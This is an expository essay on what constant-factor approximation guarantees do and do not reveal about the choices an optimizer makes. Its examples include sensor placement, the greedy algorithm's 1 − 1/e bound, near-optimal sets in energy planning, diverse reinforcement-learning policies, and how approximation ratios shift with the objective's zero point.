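# What constant-factor approximation guarantees do and do not tell us about agent behavior

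## What does a constant-factor approximation guarantee promise?

An approximation guarantee is a mathematical proof about a fast procedure that does not always find the best solution to an optimization problem. It shows that the procedure's result will always reach some fixed fraction of the best possible value, such as 63 percent, on every possible input. Computer scientists have proved such guarantees since the 1970s for routing, clustering, scheduling and selecting a few items from many. The output of such a procedure is often a course of action, such as a list of sensors to install or projects to fund. We need to know exactly what the proof bounds before we can read the guarantee as a description of behavior and conclude that an agent that achieves 63 percent of the optimum must act somewhat like one that achieves all of it.

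### One small decision

Suppose a water utility can afford two contamination sensors and has four candidate sites, A, B, C and D. Its network has eight junctions. A sensor at A would watch junctions 1 to 4, a sensor at B junctions 5 to 8, a sensor at C junctions 3 to 6, and a sensor at D only junction 1. The utility wants to watch as many junctions as it can. (Read "project" for "sensor" and "resident served" for "junction" and the mathematics stays the same.)

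This list of sites, junctions and budget is an *instance* of a general problem called maximum coverage. A *feasible solution* is any set of choices that the constraints allow, here any selection of at most two sites, and it represents what the agent does. The objective function assigns each feasible solution a number, its *objective value*, which here is the number of watched junctions. The *approximation ratio* of a solution is its objective value divided by the optimal value. This ratio is at most 1 for a maximization problem and at least 1 for a minimization problem, where lower values are better.

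A *solution distance* measures how much two solutions differ as choices, which none of these quantities does. One example is the Hamming distance, the number of sites on which two selections disagree. The selections {A, B} and {A, C} disagree about B and C, so their distance is 2. Torrico, Singh and Pokutta (2020), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm*, count the optimal items that a solution lacks, which is half the Hamming distance when the solution and the optimum have the same size.

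| Pair of sites | Junctions watched | Ratio | Distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 6 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B, C | 6 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B, D | 5 | 0.625 | 2 |
| C, D | 5 | 0.625 | 4 |
| A, D | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

Even in this example, a pair's distance from the optimum doesn't determine its value. The four pairs at distance 2 from the optimum watch between four and six junctions. The pair C and D shares no site with the optimum but watches as many junctions as the pair B and D, which shares one.

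With four sites, the utility can check all six pairs, but with 100 sites and ten sensors there are about 17 trillion selections. Maximum coverage is also NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would give fast exact methods for tens of thousands of other problems, including the map-coloring and tour-planning puzzles in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody has found a fast exact method for any of these problems.

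"Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. In *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) define an approximation algorithm with factor α as one that runs in polynomial time and returns a solution within a factor α of the best on every instance. The guarantee is *constant-factor* if α is the same for every instance size. Many guarantees are weaker. Suppose the utility asked instead for the fewest sensors that watch every junction, a problem known as set cover. Feige recounts in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that the standard algorithm may use about ln n times as many sensors as necessary, where n is the number of junctions. That factor is roughly 7 for a thousand junctions and 14 for a million.

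Nobody can quickly compute the optimum, so proofs of a ratio usually compare both the output and the optimum with a third quantity. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2009) includes the classic case of the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a set of points. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves a network that still connects all the points, so the shortest such network, which a computer can find quickly, is at most as long as the best tour. Walking around that shortest network, using each link twice and skipping points already visited, gives a tour at most twice as long as the network and therefore at most twice as long as the best tour. This proves a ratio of 2 without comparing the routes of the two tours.

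### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

Maximum coverage belongs to a large family of problems for which one very simple algorithm has a constant-factor guarantee. Two properties define the family. The objective f is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers the value. It is *submodular* if an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T and x lies outside T,

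f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

Coverage has both properties. A new sensor adds only the junctions that no earlier sensor watches, and fewer of these remain as more sensors are placed. Site A adds four junctions if it is chosen first, two if C is already in place, and one if C and D are. Dutta and colleagues give other examples, including choosing which facilities to open when each client uses the best open one.

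The *greedy algorithm* starts with nothing, adds the item with the largest immediate gain, recomputes the gains, and repeats until it has k items. Placing ten sensors among 100 sites this way takes 955 evaluations of the objective, compared with 17 trillion for exhaustive search.

In the utility's instance, the first round is a tie because A, B and C would each watch four junctions. If the algorithm takes A, B adds four more and the result is optimal. If it takes C, A and B can each add only two, so the algorithm finishes with six junctions out of a possible eight. The shortfall can also occur without a tie. If A and B watch 100 junctions each, with no overlap, and C watches 51 of A's and 50 of B's, the algorithm takes C first for 101 junctions, then B for another 50, and finishes with 151 out of a possible 200.

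### Why greedy never falls below 63 percent

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved that greedy always achieves at least three quarters of the optimal value when k is 2, and found the corresponding lower bound for every other k. Dutta and colleagues give the full proof, which is short. Assume that the empty set has value zero. Let O be an optimal selection of k items, let OPT be its value, and let the *gap* be OPT minus the value of greedy's selection so far.

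1. Take greedy's current selection and add every item of O that it lacks. The result contains O, so by monotonicity it is worth at least OPT. Together, then, the missing items would add at least the whole gap.
2. By submodularity, a missing item adds at least as much when it joins greedy's selection alone as when it joins after other missing items. So the separate gains of the missing items sum to at least their joint gain, and hence to at least the gap.
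3. At most k items are missing, so at least one of them would add 1/k of the gap or more.
4. Greedy takes the item with the largest gain of all, which is at least as large as that one's. Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap and leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it.

The gap starts at OPT. After k rounds it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times OPT, which gives

value of greedy's selection ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT.

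The fraction is 3/4 for k = 2, 19/27 (about 0.704) for k = 3, and about 0.651 for k = 10. As k grows, (1 − 1/k)^k approaches 1/e from below, so the fraction always stays above 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. The utility's unlucky run meets the 3/4 bound exactly, because adding C halves the gap from eight to four and adding A halves it again to two.

Step 4 shows that some item of O would make enough progress, but greedy may take a different item that makes at least as much. The proof uses O to set a minimum for the progress in each round, so the argument holds even if greedy's final selection and O have no items in common.

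### Why no fast algorithm does better in general

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could raise the 0.632. Two theorems rule this out, under different assumptions.

Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a family of algorithms that try every possible starting set of q items and complete each one greedily. With n candidates and fixed k this takes on the order of n^(q+1) computations, and the guaranteed fraction is

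1 − ((k − q)/k) × ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))^(k − q).

At q = 0 this is plain greedy and the formula reduces to the bound above. For k = 10, the fraction rises from 0.651 to 0.688 at q = 1 and 0.725 at q = 2, but each increase in q multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidates. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm using the same amount of computation has a better guarantee. For any fixed q, the fraction falls toward 1 − 1/e as k grows, so no polynomial amount of computation guarantees a better constant for all k. The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it assumes that the algorithm can learn about the objective only by querying the values of individual sets.

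A real utility has a map, which an algorithm could study. But Feige showed in 1998 that even when a maximum coverage instance explicitly lists which junctions each site watches, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε, for any positive ε, unless P = NP. His proof translates a certain kind of logical formula into a coverage instance. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, k sets can cover every point. If every assignment fails at least a certain fixed fraction of the clauses, no k sets cover much more than 1 − 1/e of the points. An algorithm with a guarantee even slightly above 1 − 1/e could tell these cases apart, which is NP-hard. The result also applies to algorithms that only estimate how many points the best selection would cover, without producing one.

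P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), but the question was still open in early December 2026, so Feige's result still rests on an assumption. The algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, is no longer open. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI each released on November 23.

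### Reading the number literally

The guarantee holds for every instance, with no assumption about which instances are typical. The ratio therefore describes the worst instance, which may look nothing like the one at hand. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) is an unusually clear example. The paper is about a textbook relative of greedy for items with different costs and a fixed budget. The algorithm returns either the set that greedy builds by gain per unit of cost or the best single item, whichever is more valuable. Its worst-case ratio is about 0.42944. The instances responsible have two large, valuable items and many cheap fillers. Greedy spends its budget on the fillers, which duplicate the value of the large items bit by bit, until neither large item fits. Someone whose candidate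 list has no such fillers learns rather little from the 0.429 ratio.

The ratio is also only a lower bound. Torrico and colleagues note that greedy usually does substantially better than 1 − 1/e in practice, and offer an explanation based on how clearly the optimal solution stands out from its rivals. Dutta and colleagues describe another refinement using *curvature*, the largest share of its stand-alone value that an item can lose once every other item is in place. With curvature c, the guarantee for greedy becomes (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 0.787 at c = 1/2 and tends to 1 as c goes to zero and the items stop overlapping. Curvature doesn't improve the utility's guarantee, because A and B together watch everything C would watch, so C can lose all its value and c is 1.

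The proof provides a more direct check. Steps 1 and 2 hold for any selection, so the optimum is at most the selection's value plus the k largest gains still available. After the unlucky run that ends with C and A, site B would add two junctions and D none, so no pair of sites can watch more than 6 + 2 = 8 junctions. The utility can therefore certify a ratio of at least 6/8 without finding the optimum. On a more favorable instance, the same calculation might certify 95 percent, even though the algorithm's general guarantee is still 63 percent.

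A guarantee of 0.632 does not imply that a system loses 37 percent of the optimal value, or any of it. An exact solver satisfies the guarantee, and so does a program that computes the optimum and then returns the worst selection worth at least 63.2 percent of it.

All of these guarantees bound the objective value of the selection, but they don't determine which selection is made. For the utility, a floor of 3/4 rules out every pair that includes D but allows the other three, and tie-breaking determines whether greedy installs A and B, or C and one of those two. The analysis in the lecture notes *Optimization of submodular functions* holds for any tie-break rule, because it concerns only value. Researchers who want to account for the similarity between solutions have to add it as a separate quantity. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of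 Submodular Set Functions*, do so with a bound for greedy that depends on how much its selection overlaps with the optimal one. Their bound improves on the classical one when the selection includes at least half of all candidates, the point beyond which any two selections of that size must share items.

An algorithm can have a guarantee on the value it achieves even if it chooses at random. Suppose we have a logical formula in which every clause joins three different variables with "or", and we want the assignment of true and false that satisfies the most clauses. If we set each variable by a coin flip, a clause fails only when all three of its coins land the wrong way, which happens one time in eight. On average, the coins therefore satisfy 7/8 of the clauses, which is at least 7/8 of the number the best assignment satisfies. Harsha and Charikar's notes contain this argument, and Feige lists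 7/8 among the known thresholds, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio unless P = NP. So coin flips achieve the best constant-factor guarantee available for this problem, on average, without using the formula, and two runs on the same formula will typically disagree on about half the variables.

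## How different can two near-optimal solutions be?

Two runs of the coin-flip algorithm give different solutions because the coins land differently. The greedy algorithm flips no coins, but it can still come close to the optimal value without making any of the optimal choices.

### A coverage problem with two good answers

Suppose we want to cover 16 items and can choose two sets out of four. The sets A1 and A2 contain eight items each and don't overlap, so together they cover everything. B1 contains five items from A1 and four from A2. B2 contains the remaining three items from A1 and two of the remaining four from A2.

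Greedy takes B1 first, because it covers nine items and no other set covers more than eight. After that, A1 would add three items, A2 four and B2 five, so greedy takes B2. It finishes with 14 of the 16 items, a ratio of 0.875, which is above the 3/4 that the greedy bound guarantees for two choices. Neither round involves a tie. The optimal selection is A1 and A2, which shares no sets with greedy's selection. The Hamming distance between them is 4, the largest possible with four candidates.

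The other four pairs each include one of the optimal sets and cover 13, 12, 11 and 10 items, all fewer than greedy's pair. Greedy's pair is therefore both the second best and the furthest from the best, and improving on it by swapping one set at a time requires first moving to a pair that covers fewer items.

The same thing happens in larger instances. Given a thousand separate copies of this one and a limit of 2,000 sets, greedy takes every copy of B1, then every copy of B2. It still covers 87.5 percent of the items, and none of its 2,000 sets is in the optimal solution.

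### The near-optimal set

The *near-optimal set* at ratio α contains every feasible solution worth at least α times the optimum, so an algorithm that guarantees ratio α always returns a member of this set. For a minimization problem, the set contains every feasible solution whose objective value is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023), a study of energy planning, uses this second definition.

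In the coverage problem, the near-optimal set at 0.875 has only two members, but they are as far apart as two selections can be. A near-optimal set can also be very large. Suppose we want the most valuable selection of ten items from ten worth 1 each and ten worth 0.99 each, where a selection's value is the sum of its items' values. The optimum takes the ten items worth 1, for a total of 10, and replacing any of them with a 0.99 item lowers the total by 0.01. The worst selection takes all ten 0.99 items and is worth 9.9. So all 184,756 ways of choosing ten items out of twenty reach at least 99 percent of the optimum.

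| Guaranteed ratio | Selections that satisfy it | Optimal items a selection may lack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 184,756 | up to 10 |
| 0.995 | 124,130 | up to 5 |
| 0.998 | 2,126 | up to 2 |
| 0.999 | 101 | up to 1 |
| above 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

Every possible selection in this example meets a 99 percent guarantee, which would be a remarkable result to prove for most hard problems. The greedy algorithm finds the exact optimum here because the items don't overlap, but someone who knew only that an algorithm guarantees 99 percent could not rule out any selection.

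When the items are worth nearly the same, the choice between them hardly affects the objective, but it can still matter to people. Suppose the items are possible clinics, with the first ten in one town and the other ten in another. Building every clinic in one town rather than the other would then change the objective by only 1 percent, but the residents would care which town was chosen.

### Two broken equations, hundreds of different variables

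A more elaborate construction combines a very high ratio with a large distance. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) used two language-model agents to help design test problems that would be hard for ordinary optimization software. They produced nine graphs, each with a *planted* optimum, meaning a best solution that the designers chose in advance.

Each graph comes from a system of yes-or-no variables and an equal number of equations, from 240 in the smallest system to 999 in the largest. Each equation involves three variables and fixes whether the number of yeses among them is odd or even (an XOR constraint), and each variable appears in three equations. The researchers picked an assignment of yes and no, set the equations to match it, and checked that no other assignment satisfies them all.

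Assignments that violate exactly two equations satisfy more than 99 percent of the system, but even the nearest of them is far from the planted assignment. Across the nine systems, the nearest one differs from it in between 36 and 42 percent of the variables. That is 86 of the 240 variables in the smallest system and 404 of the 999 in the largest. The average difference over all pairs of violated equations is about half the variables.

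The reason is that repairing one equation breaks others. If we start from the planted assignment and flip one variable, we break all three equations that contain it. We can repair one of them by flipping a second variable in it, but this breaks the two other equations that contain the second variable. The damage stops spreading only where two flips meet in the same equation and cancel. The systems have no short loops, so flips that spread from the same variable pass through many equations before they meet again. By the time all but two equations hold, the flips have spread through a large part of the system.

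The same point has a compact algebraic form. Write the system as Hx = c, with arithmetic modulo 2, where H records which variables appear in which equations. Let x* be the planted assignment and let **1**_S mark the set S of violated equations. Then the assignment that violates exactly those equations is

x = x* + H⁻¹**1**_S.

H has only three ones in each row, but adding two columns of its inverse typically gives ones in about half the positions. Each of those ones marks a variable on which x and x* disagree.

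Optimization software receives these equations only as a graph, with four vertices for each equation, one for each way of satisfying it, and edges between vertices that conflict. The task is to select as many vertices as possible without selecting both ends of an edge. The best solution has one vertex per equation. Verma and colleagues made 154 eight-hour runs with thirteen solver configurations, and none found an optimum. On the seven largest graphs, the best selections were 98.4 to 98.9 percent of the optimal size.

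The researchers then compared the solvers' selections on these seven graphs with the planted one. When a selection assigned a variable a consistent value, that value differed from the planted assignment about half the time. For about three quarters of the equations represented in a selection, the solver had chosen a different vertex from the planted one. Random guessing would give similar results, since it is wrong about half the time with two values and three quarters of the time with four vertices. A solution worth more than 98 percent of the optimum thus revealed almost nothing about the optimal choices.

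These systems are not inherently difficult. A program that detects the hidden equations and solves them by ordinary elimination found the optimum of each graph in under 0.08 seconds.

Something similar can happen when the objective measures how well a guess fits some data. Sheldon and Young (2018), in *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses*, give the example of reconstructing the inside of an object from X-ray images. A reconstruction may reproduce the images almost perfectly and still have a very different interior from the real object. If we want to know what is inside, we should measure the distance to the true structure, but that distance can be hard to keep small. For several well-known NP-complete problems with n yes-or-no choices, Sheldon and Young prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within n/2 − n^ε choices of a correct solution, for any positive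 ε. A random guess gets only about n/2 choices wrong, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can do only slightly better than guessing.

### Is this only a worst-case effect?

We built the first two examples by hand, Verma and colleagues designed theirs to defeat solvers, and the theorem of Sheldon and Young is about worst cases, so none of these shows that typical instances have near-optimal solutions that are far apart. In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) describes many problems for which large random instances also have such solutions.

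An instance has the *overlap gap property* if any two solutions within a certain margin of the optimal value are either close together or far apart. More precisely, there are two distances ν₁ < ν₂ such that no two of these near-optimal solutions are at a distance strictly between ν₁ and ν₂. The coverage problem at ratio 0.875 is a small example, with two near-optimal selections at distance 4 and none between them.

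Gamarnik's first detailed example is number partitioning. We draw N random weights from a normal distribution and split them into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. The smallest possible difference is typically around √N × 2^(−N). His counting argument is especially simple for splits whose difference is within a constant factor of that minimum.

1. A given split comes that close with a probability of about 2^(−N). Two given splits both do so with a probability of about 2^(−2N).
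2. The number of pairs of splits that disagree on a fraction δ of the items is about 2^(N + H(δ)N). Here H is the binary entropy, which is 1 at δ = 1/2 and smaller everywhere else.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of near-optimal pairs at that distance, about 2^((H(δ) − 1)N). As N grows, this vanishes for every δ except 1/2.

Two different splits that are both within a constant factor of the best will almost certainly disagree on about half the items, as two unrelated series of coin flips would. (Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't count as a different split.) No known fast algorithm comes anywhere near a constant factor for this problem, so the result describes the solutions that exist, not what algorithms in use produce.

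The gap also appears at more familiar ratios. Imagine a club of N people in which any two members know each other with probability 1/2, and look for the largest group whose members all know one another. It typically has about 2 log₂ N members. Consider two such groups, each with a × log₂ N members. Once a is above about 1.71, or 85 percent of the maximum size, the number of members they share cannot lie between (1 − s) log₂ N and (1 + s) log₂ N, where

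s = √(1 − 2(2a − a²)).

At 95 percent of the maximum size, a is 1.9 and s is about 0.79. Two groups of this size share either at least 94 percent of their members or at most 11 percent.

This gap limits how an algorithm can respond to changes in its input. An algorithm is *stable* if a small change to the instance changes its solution only slightly. Redrawing one acquaintance at a time gradually turns one random club into an unrelated one, and Gamarnik explains that the gap persists along the whole sequence. Every near-optimal group in a later club is either close to the group that the algorithm found at the start or far from it, and by the end only far ones remain. To stay near-optimal, a stable algorithm's solution would have to get from close to far, but it changes too little at each step to jump the gap. So at some step its solution is not near-optimal. Above the threshold where the gap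 appears, no algorithm can be both stable and reliably near-optimal.

If we change the required parity in any two of the parity equations, the unique exact solution changes in at least 86 variables, so the output of any exact solver must also change substantially.

Some random problems have no gap. Gamarnik describes fast algorithms that come close to the optimum for certain models of disordered magnets, and they succeed in exactly the cases without a gap.

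### Power systems at almost the same cost

Random instances still aren't practical ones, which usually have more structure. Energy planners have examined the near-optimal sets of practical models directly. A typical model chooses how much wind, solar, storage and transmission capacity to build in each region, and minimizes the total cost of meeting demand. Finding the cheapest plan is only the first step. The planner then adds a constraint that the cost must stay within, say, 5 percent of the minimum, and replaces the objective with a new one, such as building as little onshore wind as possible. Maximizing onshore wind under the same constraint gives the other end of the range. (With a measure of harm as the new objective, this would find the worst side effect that the cost limit allows.)

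Neumann and Brown (2021), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied this method to a fully renewable European electricity system. They found that a wide range of investments is possible if costs can rise just 0.5 percent above the minimum. But even a plan allowed to cost 10 percent more than the minimum appeared to need either onshore or offshore wind, some hydrogen storage, and some grid reinforcement.

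So the cost limit constrains combinations of choices more than individual ones. A plan can leave out either onshore or offshore wind, but leaving out both is expensive. The follow-up, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021), also varied the assumed technology prices. Wind, long-term storage and some grid reinforcement remained important, and many different plans still came close to the minimum cost.

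Unlike Gamarnik's problems, these models are linear programs, in which the cost and all the constraints are linear and capacities can take any value in a range. If two plans are feasible and each costs at most 5 percent more than the minimum, then any mixture of the two is also feasible and within 5 percent of the minimum. The near-optimal set is therefore connected. A planner can move gradually from a near-optimal plan dominated by onshore wind to one dominated by offshore wind without exceeding the 5 percent limit. If the model includes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a particular power line, the near-optimal set may not be connected.

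Pushing one technology at a time to its limits does not reveal the whole region. In *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2020) first find the region's boundaries and then sample plans from its interior. *G-ORACLE* (2026) is a geometric method for exploring all near-optimal designs quickly. Re-running a model with different prices does not replace this kind of search. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* points out that the resulting plans are optimal for their own prices but may not be near-optimal for the original ones, and may not represent the full range.

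### Ten ways to stand up

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to collect as much reward as possible, so the solution is the agent's behavior itself. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) trained sets of policies to be as different from one another as possible while each earned at least a fixed fraction α of the optimal reward. They measured difference by comparing the average positions and velocities of the body's joints under each policy.

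One of their tasks rewards a simulated two-legged walker for standing. With α set to 0.9, the method found ten policies, including standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forward or backward, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. Lower values of α allowed more diversity. The researchers didn't know the true optimum, so they estimated it from a policy trained on reward alone. The 90 percent is therefore a target relative to that estimate and not a proven guarantee.

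The differences also mattered in practice, because policies that were nearly equal in the original task were no longer equal once conditions changed. The researchers altered the simulation, for example by disabling some joints at intervals, tested all ten policies in the new conditions, and kept the best one. Under large changes, it earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much as a policy trained only for reward.

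Measured ranges like these are minimums, because a better search may find more variety. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, applied the same method to robot arms and found much less variety. When they asked for five different ways to press a button, all five policies often used the same part of the robot. Yet the part varied from one training run to the next, so several solutions were available, and chance determined which one each run found. They then added a stage that searches over whole movements before training any policies. Averaged over four tasks, the resulting policies were 1.5 times as diverse as those of the best competing method, with similar task performance.

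Language models can also differ in style while performing about equally well. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained groups of five variants of a small model to solve mathematics problems. In some groups the variants trained independently, while in others a second reward pushed them apart in style, measured by their use of code, mathematical symbols, formatting and explicit checking. The second reward barely changed the variants' accuracy, even though the method doesn't require them to reach a fixed fraction of the best score.

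| Model and training | Accuracy | Effective number of styles | Variant identified from its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, pushed apart | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, pushed apart | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that guesses which of the five variants wrote a solution (chance is 20 percent). One variant regularly added Python code to its answers, and another wrote in itemized lists. The variants differed mostly in presentation rather than mathematical strategy, as expected, since the second reward mainly measured presentation.

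The independently trained variants ended up with nearly identical styles, so a broad near-optimal set doesn't mean that ordinary training will produce varied behavior. Training can repeatedly find solutions in the same small region of that set. In the video game Seaquest, every policy that Hedayatian and colleagues trained independently patrolled near the sea floor. When they pushed policies to behave differently from one another, some moved into shallower water. In four of five runs, the best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

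## Does the ratio depend on how the objective is written?

These comparisons all use percentages, such as 90 percent of the optimal reward or 5 percent above the minimum cost. Such percentages depend on where the objective's zero is set, so moving the zero changes them without changing any agent's behavior.

Suppose a vaccination plan would save 60 lives in a town of 1,000 people, and the best possible plan would save 100, so the ratio is 0.60. If the health agency instead counts everyone still alive at the end of the year, including the 900 residents who were never in danger, the same two plans score 960 and 1,000, and the ratio is 0.96. If it counts only lives saved beyond the 60 that last year's plan would save, the scores are 0 and 40, and the ratio is 0.

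All three objectives rank the plans in the same order, so an agent that maximizes one of them maximizes the others too. Adding a constant c to both values gives a ratio of (60 + c)/(100 + c), which rises from 0 toward 1 as c grows from −60. An agency could report 99 percent by adding 3,900. Changing the unit does not change the ratio, because it multiplies both values by the same number.

The greedy algorithm also makes the same choices under all three objectives, because adding a constant to the objective does not change any of the gains it compares. The proof of its 63 percent guarantee assumed that the empty selection has value zero. Without that assumption, the same steps show that greedy closes at least 63 percent of the gap between the empty selection's value and the optimum. If the empty selection is worth 900 and the optimum 1,000, greedy reaches at least 963, a guaranteed ratio of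 0.963.

Adding a constant to the objective also changes which solutions count as near-optimal. Suppose an energy planner's cheapest plan costs €100 billion, and the planner accepts any plan that costs up to 5 percent more, or €5 billion. If the model also includes €100 billion in network costs that no plan can avoid, the same 5 percent allows €10 billion, so plans that cost between €5 billion and €10 billion more than the cheapest now count as near-optimal.

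### Where the zero comes from

Sometimes the zero is natural. If the objective is the number of junctions that sensors watch, its value is zero when no sensors are installed. Doing nothing is a reasonable zero for any agent whose job is to add something to an existing situation. It works less well for an agent that is already flying an aircraft, because doing nothing may be the worst option.

An approximation ratio can be defined for an objective that has no natural zero. *Warm-Started QAOA with Aligned Mixers Converges Slowly Near the Poles* (2024), a paper on quantum optimization, assumes only that the objective is never negative and not zero everywhere. That makes the division possible, but the condition holds whether the objective counts the survivors in the town or the lives saved.

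Utilities have no natural zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in their 1944 book that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. But if a function u describes the person's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because both functions rank all gambles in the same order. *Pinpointing Utility* therefore treats a utility function as a class of functions that differ only in scale and zero. The claim "the agent achieves 60 percent of the maximum utility" is true for some functions in the class and false for others, so it has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a zero.

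Reward models have the same freedom. Developers of language models train these models to score answers, using human judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. In the standard version, the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. An answer might score 2 where the best one scores 4, or 102 where the best one scores 104, and no amount of comparison data could favor one version over the other. The ratio is 0.5 in the first version and 0.98 in the second.

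### Canceling the fewest meetings or keeping the most

Some problems have an objective that can be measured from either of two natural zero points. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 meeting requests, 500 from each of two departments. Some requests from one department clash with some from the other, and the assistant must cancel requests until no clashes remain. In a graph with a vertex for each request and an edge between any two that clash, the canceled requests form a *vertex cover*, a set that includes at least one end of every edge. The remaining requests form an *independent set*, a set with no edges between its members. Canceling as few requests as possible is the same task as keeping as many as possible, because the numbers canceled and kept always add up to 1,000.

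Suppose also that we can divide all the requests into 500 clashing pairs (a *perfect matching*). We must cancel at least one request from each pair, and canceling all 500 requests from one department removes every clash, so the smallest vertex cover has exactly 500 vertices.

The standard approximation algorithm finds a clashing pair, cancels both requests, and repeats until no clashes remain. The pairs it finds have no requests in common, and any solution must cancel at least one request from each, so the algorithm never cancels more than twice as many as necessary. But here it may find all 500 pairs and cancel all 1,000 requests. The cancelled requests form a vertex cover with a ratio of 1,000/500 = 2, which satisfies the guarantee. No requests remain for the independent set, which could have had 500, so the ratio for that objective is 0.

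This is common. Ausiello and Paschos observe in *Differential approximation* (2005) that almost every graph has a perfect matching, even if it has relatively few edges. In a graph with a perfect matching, the smallest vertex cover includes at least half of the vertices, so every vertex cover is within a factor of 2 of the optimum and the guarantee rules none of them out.

The assistant could add a cleanup step that restores any request that no longer clashes with a remaining one, but this may help very little. Suppose each department has one request that clashes with all of the other department's requests, except that these two don't clash with each other. If the assistant restores these two first, every other request clashes with one of them, so the assistant keeps two meetings out of a possible 500.

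When clashes occur only between two groups, fast exact methods exist, so no approximation is needed. For graphs in general, what theorists can prove depends heavily on how the objective is written. For vertex cover, guaranteeing any factor below 2 is NP-hard, according to a proof by an OpenAI model in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Earlier arguments for this limit depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which the same model also proved, as Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). So unless P = NP, 2 is the best constant a fast algorithm can guarantee when the objective is to minimize canceled requests, and no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction when the objective is to maximize kept ones.

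The travelling salesman problem has a similar weakness. The method that doubles the shortest connecting network guarantees a factor of 2 only if a direct leg is never longer than a detour. We can make any table of distances meet this condition by adding a large enough constant to each leg. Suppose there are ten cities, no leg is longer than 100, and the best tour has length 50. Adding 100 to each leg makes the best tour 1,050 long, so the method finds a tour of at most 2,100. Subtracting the extra 1,000 gives a guarantee of at most 1,100 in the original distances, which every tour meets because ten legs of at most 100 can't total more than 1,000.

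### Measuring from the worst solution

*Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* (Zemel, 1981) set out the properties that a proper measure of solution quality should have. As *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo) summarizes them, the measure should be smaller for better solutions, zero for optimal ones, and the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent instances. The approximation ratio violates the last requirement, since canceling all the meetings has a different ratio as a vertex cover than as an independent set.

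A suitable measure must give the same score when the objective is scaled or shifted. Ausiello and Paschos report that no such measure can use only the solution's value and the optimal value. For example, dividing 60 and 100 by 40 and then adding 97.5 turns them into 99 and 100. Scaling and shifting can turn any pair of unequal values into any other pair in the same order, so a measure unaffected by both would have to give every suboptimal solution the same score unless it also used a third value.

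The *differential ratio* uses the value of the worst feasible solution:

δ = (worst − found) / (worst − best).

The differential ratio is 1 for an optimal solution and 0 for the worst one, for both maximization and minimization. Constants added to the objective drop out when one value is subtracted from another, and multipliers drop out when the differences are divided. If the worst vaccination plan would save 20 lives, the plan that saves 60 has a differential ratio of 0.5 under all three ways of counting. Canceling all 1,000 meetings scores 0 and canceling 750 scores 0.5, whether we count the meetings canceled or the meetings kept.

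The differential ratio also gives a meaningful number for utilities. Rearranging the formula gives

found = δ × best + (1 − δ) × worst.

An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the solution it found and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability δ and the worst with probability 1 − δ.

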